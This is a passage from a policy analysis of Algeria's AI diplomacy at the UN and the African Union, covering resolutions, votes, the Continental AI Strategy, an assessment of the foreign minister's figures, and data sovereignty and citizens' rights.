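The United States led the first resolution, 78/265 of March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. More than 120 other states backed it, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. It calls on governments to protect human rights in the design and use of AI and to help developing countries benefit from the technology. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of July 2024, which concerns cooperation on training, infrastructure and other AI capacity and also had well over 100 sponsors. These totals don't show whether Algeria was a sponsor. The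 Chinese text more closely matches the help Algeria requested in the Security Council, but the American one also covers the AI divide, so Algeria did not need to choose between them.

The third resolution, in August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes their purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026.

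All three resolutions cover only non-military AI. This is a problem for Attaf's argument that the dialogue's success depends partly on rules for military uses. The dialogue can discuss equal access to AI and control over data, but its mandate excludes military AI, so Algeria has to pursue that part of its programme through the First Committee, the exchanges in Geneva or a separate treaty negotiation.

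Consensus on the scientific panel ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to two over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Dozens of the 193 member states abstained or did not vote, so the totals do not show what Algeria did.

### The divided vote of November 2026

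The Assembly split much more evenly in late November 2026 over a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI. The Second Committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

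The text affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and supports the scientific panel and the dialogue. According to Kommersant, it also says governments should respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Little of this is controversial, and the objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to the procedure. The United States argued that the text favoured particular technologies.

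Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that want to build a digital future without dictation from a few states and corporations. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in making AI and writing its rules. Algeria has used very similar language. But the co-authors Kommersant names are Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and neither news report gives Algeria's vote.

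Algeria's earlier statements would have supported more than one way of voting. Mexico voted yes while insisting that states respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia, which shares Algeria's concern about access for poorer countries, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. This objection was more practical than most raised in the debate, since an equal right to speak is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to send experts.

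### Declarations outside the UN

Algeria has been less willing to join texts that groups of countries write outside the UN. It is not among the published signatories of the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the Paris summit in February 2025. The AU Commission signed, but that does not commit the AU's member states. Algeria has also not endorsed the 2023 American political declaration that sets guidelines for military AI, which its neighbours Libya and Morocco support.

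Algeria's absence from the military declaration is easy to reconcile with its speeches. A government that wants binding rules may not want to endorse a voluntary substitute, especially one that the United States wrote. But the declaration's guidelines contain some of the detail that Algeria's own proposals lack, such as legal reviews of new weapons, testing, and training for the people who use military AI. Algeria could have endorsed them and still asked for a treaty.

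The same explanation works less well for the Paris statement, which promoted wider access to AI and a smaller digital divide, much of what Algeria wanted. Algeria gave no public reason for not signing. Its relations with France, which hosted the summit with India as co-chair, were in serious crisis at the time, partly because France had recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in July 2024. That crisis may explain the missing signature better than the statement's content does.

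The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two international summits on the responsible use of military AI, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and then brought the subject to the General Assembly through resolution 79/239. Algeria voted for the resolution, although it created no more legal obligations than the summit declarations had.

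## What has Algeria done on AI in the African Union, and how does it speak for the Global South?

Algeria took part in the AU's collective decisions on AI and later cited the Continental AI Strategy at the UN, but no public record shows that it drafted the strategy or paid for any of the work. Its own contributions are a start-up conference in Algiers, a minister's speech to the AU Peace and Security Council in April 2026, and a seat on a new African council on AI. At the UN it has made a broader argument for the Global South, a loose name for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

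### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU produced its AI strategy quickly. In February 2024 the Executive Council approved an outline and told the AU Commission to speed up work on the full text. According to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), African communications ministers unanimously endorsed the strategy on 13 June. The Executive Council did the same in Accra five weeks later.

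The strategy's five main aims are to use AI for development, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and encourage cooperation. Arthur-Mensah's *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa* reported that an AU commissioner at the Accra meeting also presented it as a way to protect African identity, culture and dignity. The strategy covers military AI only briefly. The outline warned that inaccurate predictions or autonomous weapons could worsen conflicts, and proposed a group of experts to study the problem, according to *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the AU.

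According to ALGERIATECH's *AI policy 2026* (2026), the first phase runs from 2025 to 2026 and is meant for groundwork such as national AI strategies. It is almost over, and much of the groundwork is unfinished. In April 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council was still asking states to speed up their national strategies and the AU Commission to speed up work on a planned African AI fund. Algeria adopted its national strategy in December 2024, which puts it ahead of many members.

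Algeria also helps carry out the continental strategy through the Africa AI Council, a body outside the AU. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and technology companies, launched the council in 2025. Algeria's telecommunications minister, Sid Ali Zerrouki, is one of its 15 members, according to ALGERIATECH's *Africa AI Council* (2026). He attended its second meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, where members adopted a two-year roadmap and set up six committees to implement the strategy, which the AU had endorsed two years earlier. His ministry called this "the actual launch of the council's work", according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Participates in Geneva in the Second Meeting* (2026).

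### The AU Peace and Security Council

The AU Peace and Security Council has held at least four meetings on AI. Algeria was not a member during the first two. It won a three-year seat in April 2025, replacing Morocco, after a February vote failed to fill the seat.

| Date | Subject | Chair | Algeria a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | AI and its impact on peace and security | Uganda | No |
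| 20 March 2025 | The same, at ministerial level | Morocco | No |
| 9 March 2026 | Women's leadership, AI and online violence | Eswatini | Yes |
| 16 April 2026 | AI governance, peace and security, at ministerial level | Ethiopia | Yes |

The June 2024 meeting was open, so Algeria could have spoken without being a member of the AU Peace and Security Council. The Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* names speakers from the AU, the UN, Egypt and civil society, but no Algerian. It also mentions statements by member states without listing them.

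At that meeting the Council asked for a study of AI's effects on peace and democracy, an advisory group that would report every six months, and frameworks to oversee military AI. It also wanted a common African position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict. That position could supply much of the detail missing from Algeria's proposed binding framework. In March 2025 the Council also proposed an African charter on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

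The advisory group has existed since March 2025, but in April 2026 the Council was still urging the AU Commission to finish the study and a broader common position on AI, peace and democracy. This delay weakens the African case for a larger role in writing global rules, because African states agree that they want influence but have not yet agreed on a detailed text to promote.

Algeria's first turn chairing the AU Peace and Security Council came in August 2025, under its ambassador, Mohamed Khaled (AU Peace and Security Council, 2025). Amani Africa's history of the Council's AI meetings lists none for that month, although Attaf raised AI in New York a few weeks later.

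Algeria's clearest action in this body came at the April 2026 meeting. Noureddine Ouadah, the minister for start-ups and the knowledge economy, called for an integrated continental framework for AI governance and described Algeria's own efforts, according to the Algerian state news agency APS in *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026).

Ouadah's proposal addresses a real problem because several AU institutions have worked on AI separately. The AU's development agency, for example, published its own white paper and roadmap alongside the Continental AI Strategy. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) also recommends a single framework for the whole AU. But the idea was not new, since the Council had asked for options for continental AI governance in June 2024, before Algeria joined it. According to APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*,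 Morocco proposed more specific measures at one of the ministerial meetings, including early warning of manipulated information and arrangements for dealing with online platforms.

The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* (2026), adopted at the April meeting, supports rules in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". It goes further than Attaf did in New York, where he required only that a human take the decision. But the wording is the Council's, and Algeria was one of the 15 members that adopted it.

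### Algeria's credentials

In December 2024 Bendjama described some of Algeria's work on AI to the UN Security Council. He said the third African Start-up Conference, which Algiers had hosted two weeks earlier, brought together over 500 start-ups from 50 African countries. He also cited a national AI research and innovation strategy for 2020–2030, a scientific council for AI and specialised higher education.

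The conference is the best evidence of Algerian leadership within Africa. Its theme was "Reimagining Africa through Artificial Intelligence", and the AU Peace and Security Council acknowledged its results in the April 2026 communiqué. In the same communiqué, the Council gave equal attention to a policy meeting that Ethiopia hosted in May 2025. It also expressed support for Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, whom African leaders appointed as the AU's champion for AI in February 2026. Algeria is one of several governments competing for influence in this field.

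Algeria has continued to host such events. The UN envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, visited Algiers in spring 2026 and praised the country's digital strategy and its scientific council, according to Algerian Radio's *Global Africa Tech 2026* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Algeria’s startup minister meets UN digital envoy* (2026) reports that he and Ouadah agreed to coordinate more closely on African AI initiatives. Algeria's funding is less well documented. In 2023 it promised $1 billion for development projects in Africa, but not specifically for AI.

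These credentials concern civilian technology. They support Algeria's requests for training and infrastructure, but they don't show how its armed forces use AI or what limits they accept. That information would be better evidence for Algeria's position on military AI.

### The argument for the Global South

Algeria's argument begins with the AI divide, which Bendjama told the UN Security Council was a matter of "sovereignty itself". Attaf later connected Africa's small share of data capacity to digital sovereignty. Neither explained the connection in detail, but the reasoning seems to be that a government that runs its hospitals, tax offices or army on foreign AI depends on companies it does not control. Those companies can raise prices or withdraw the service, by choice or on orders from their home governments.

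Not every country necessarily needs to build its own AI. Countries import aircraft and medicines without losing their independence, particularly when they can choose among suppliers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the December 2024 meeting that free, open models would let people everywhere adapt AI to their own languages and cultures. A country that can download a model is less exposed to a foreign company's decisions, but it still needs electricity, computers and trained staff to run it. Open models therefore make the infrastructure Algeria has requested more useful.

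Bendjama also called for developing countries to help write the rules as "equal architects." There is a practical reason for this as well as one of fairness. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the September 2025 debate that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. Governments whose citizens use those languages are more likely to notice these failures and insist on tests for them.

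Attaf then said that Africa had missed the industrial and information revolutions because of colonisation and its repercussions. This is partly right. Colonial governments mostly developed African economies to export raw materials and provided little schooling, and most Algerians could not read when the country became independent in 1962. But Britain industrialised before European states had colonised most of Africa, and the internet spread decades after most African countries became independent. Later decisions also mattered. For example, Algeria's mobile operators launched 3G service only in December 2013, long after many African countries had it. The colonial history is still a good reason to help African countries catch up.

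Finally, Attaf rejected the use of Africa as a testing ground for new technologies, especially military and security ones. Algeria has a particular reason for this concern, which he did not mention. France carried out 17 nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara between 1960 and 1966. The danger with AI is also real. In the same debate, Slovenia's president named Sudan, along with Gaza and Ukraine, as a place where armies were trying out new technology. Dersso and Habu describe drones as weapons of choice in several African conflicts and want the AU to pay more attention to autonomous drones and algorithmic targeting.

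But African governments often buy these systems themselves. Refusing to be a testing ground would therefore require limits on African armies and police forces as well as on foreign suppliers. Attaf made a general request for clear rules but proposed no such limits. The AU could start by asking its members to report which military AI systems they buy and how they test them.

Algeria took a similar approach to AI in March 2026 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. In the Embassy of Algeria in The Hague's *Statement on behalf of H.E Salima Abdelhak* (2025), whose heading apparently misprints the year, Algeria asked states to consider AI's benefits mainly under Article XI, which covers economic and technological cooperation in chemistry. It wanted to leave the risks to a working group on terrorism. Terrorists are a reasonable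 concern, but the proposal does not cover the risk that governments could use AI to develop chemical weapons, which some, including Syria's, have used.

### Are Attaf's figures right?

In September 2025, Attaf supported his case by putting internet coverage at 38% in Africa and more than 68% worldwide, without naming sources. These figures match 2024 estimates by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, but the ITU was estimating the share of people who use the internet, not the share who have coverage. Mobile broadband signals reach more than four-fifths of people in the ITU's Africa region. Many of those who stay offline cannot afford a phone or data, so building more masts would not help them much.

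The ITU also counts Algeria and the rest of North Africa as Arab states, so its 38% figure excludes them. About three-quarters of Algerians use the internet. For 2025, the ITU estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region and 74% worldwide were online, so the gap that Attaf described remains.

Attaf's claim about regulation is the weakest. According to the UN Security Council transcript, he said that only 10 of the AU's 55 members have adopted the necessary rules on information technology. AL24 News reported "fewer than 10" and referred to their level of organisation in the field. Neither version defines what is necessary. More than 30 African states have data protection laws, so either he meant something narrower or the figure is wrong.

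His comparison of population with data capacity is better supported. Africa has nearly 19% of the world's people, slightly more than the 18% he gave, and industry estimates usually put its share of data centre capacity at around 1%. Amani Africa gives about the same share for AI computing. The 1% figure is also the most relevant to his argument, because it shows how much of the continent's computing must take place elsewhere.

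### Sierra Leone and Somalia

The other African members of the UN Security Council made related arguments, sometimes more specifically than Algeria did. In December 2024, Bendjama mentioned the Continental AI Strategy in a single sentence, while Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Kanu, described the AU Peace and Security Council's June communiqué at some length, including its plans for AI in mediation and its request for oversight of military uses. Sierra Leone cited AU decisions again in September 2025, but Attaf cited none.

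Attaf's warning of development and digital divides between North and South uses almost the same phrase as the AU's June 2024 communiqué. His refusal to let Africa become a testing ground does not appear in that communiqué or the one from April 2026. He presented it as the view of the whole continent, and many African governments may well agree, but it is safest to treat it as Algeria's position.

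Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, also read history differently from Attaf, who complained that Africa had missed out on earlier technologies. Kabba said Africans had been victims of those technologies, because ships carried them into slavery and gunpowder killed them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. His account is a stronger argument for restraining AI than Attaf's, which is mainly an argument for access to it.

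Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, focused more on who owns the technology now. He warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control the data and systems that African communities depend on. His remedies included control over data, digital literacy and home-grown technology. He also asked more of the UN Security Council than Attaf did, calling on it to promote guidelines for AI in peacekeeping and security operations and to support regular monitoring of AI threats.

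### Sovereignty and citizens' rights

A government can use sovereignty over data against its own citizens. Requiring companies to store data within the country may make the data harder for foreign governments to reach but easier for the local police. In its statements on AI, Algeria discusses the danger of foreign access much more than the danger of access by its own police.

Bendjama told the UN Security Council that human rights, humanitarian principles and the UN Charter "remain the foundation of any military applications of AI", but he did not discuss surveillance by civilian authorities. Attaf's speech mentions legal and moral challenges, state sovereignty and social cohesion, but not human rights. The statement on chemical weapons promises responsible, ethical and secure AI, but does not mention rights. Sierra Leone was more explicit in December 2024, when Kanu called for privacy and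 protection against the use of AI for surveillance and social control.

A good reply to this objection is that a state needs some power over foreign companies to protect its citizens from them, and a privacy law is of little use if the government cannot enforce it. Algeria has had a data protection law since 2018. But the reply works only if the law and the courts also restrain the government. Algerian authorities have prosecuted people for social media posts and have repeatedly cut internet access during school-leaving exams to prevent cheating, so citizens there have reason to want protection from the state as well as from foreign companies.

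In June 2024 the AU's Peace and Security Council told member states to regulate AI in accordance with human rights law. In the April 2026 communiqué, which Algeria helped to adopt, the Council expressed concern about privacy violations and called for respect for international law, but did not mention human rights by name. Dersso and Habu want a fuller human rights framework that covers biometric surveillance, facial recognition and other tools of digital repression.

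Algeria could support stronger protection through an existing AU treaty, the 2014 Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, without waiting for a new one on AI. The AU's Peace and Security Council urged every member state to ratify the convention in June 2024, and Sierra Leone told the UN Security Council that it had joined. Algeria was not among the 15 states whose ratifications brought the convention into force in June 2023.
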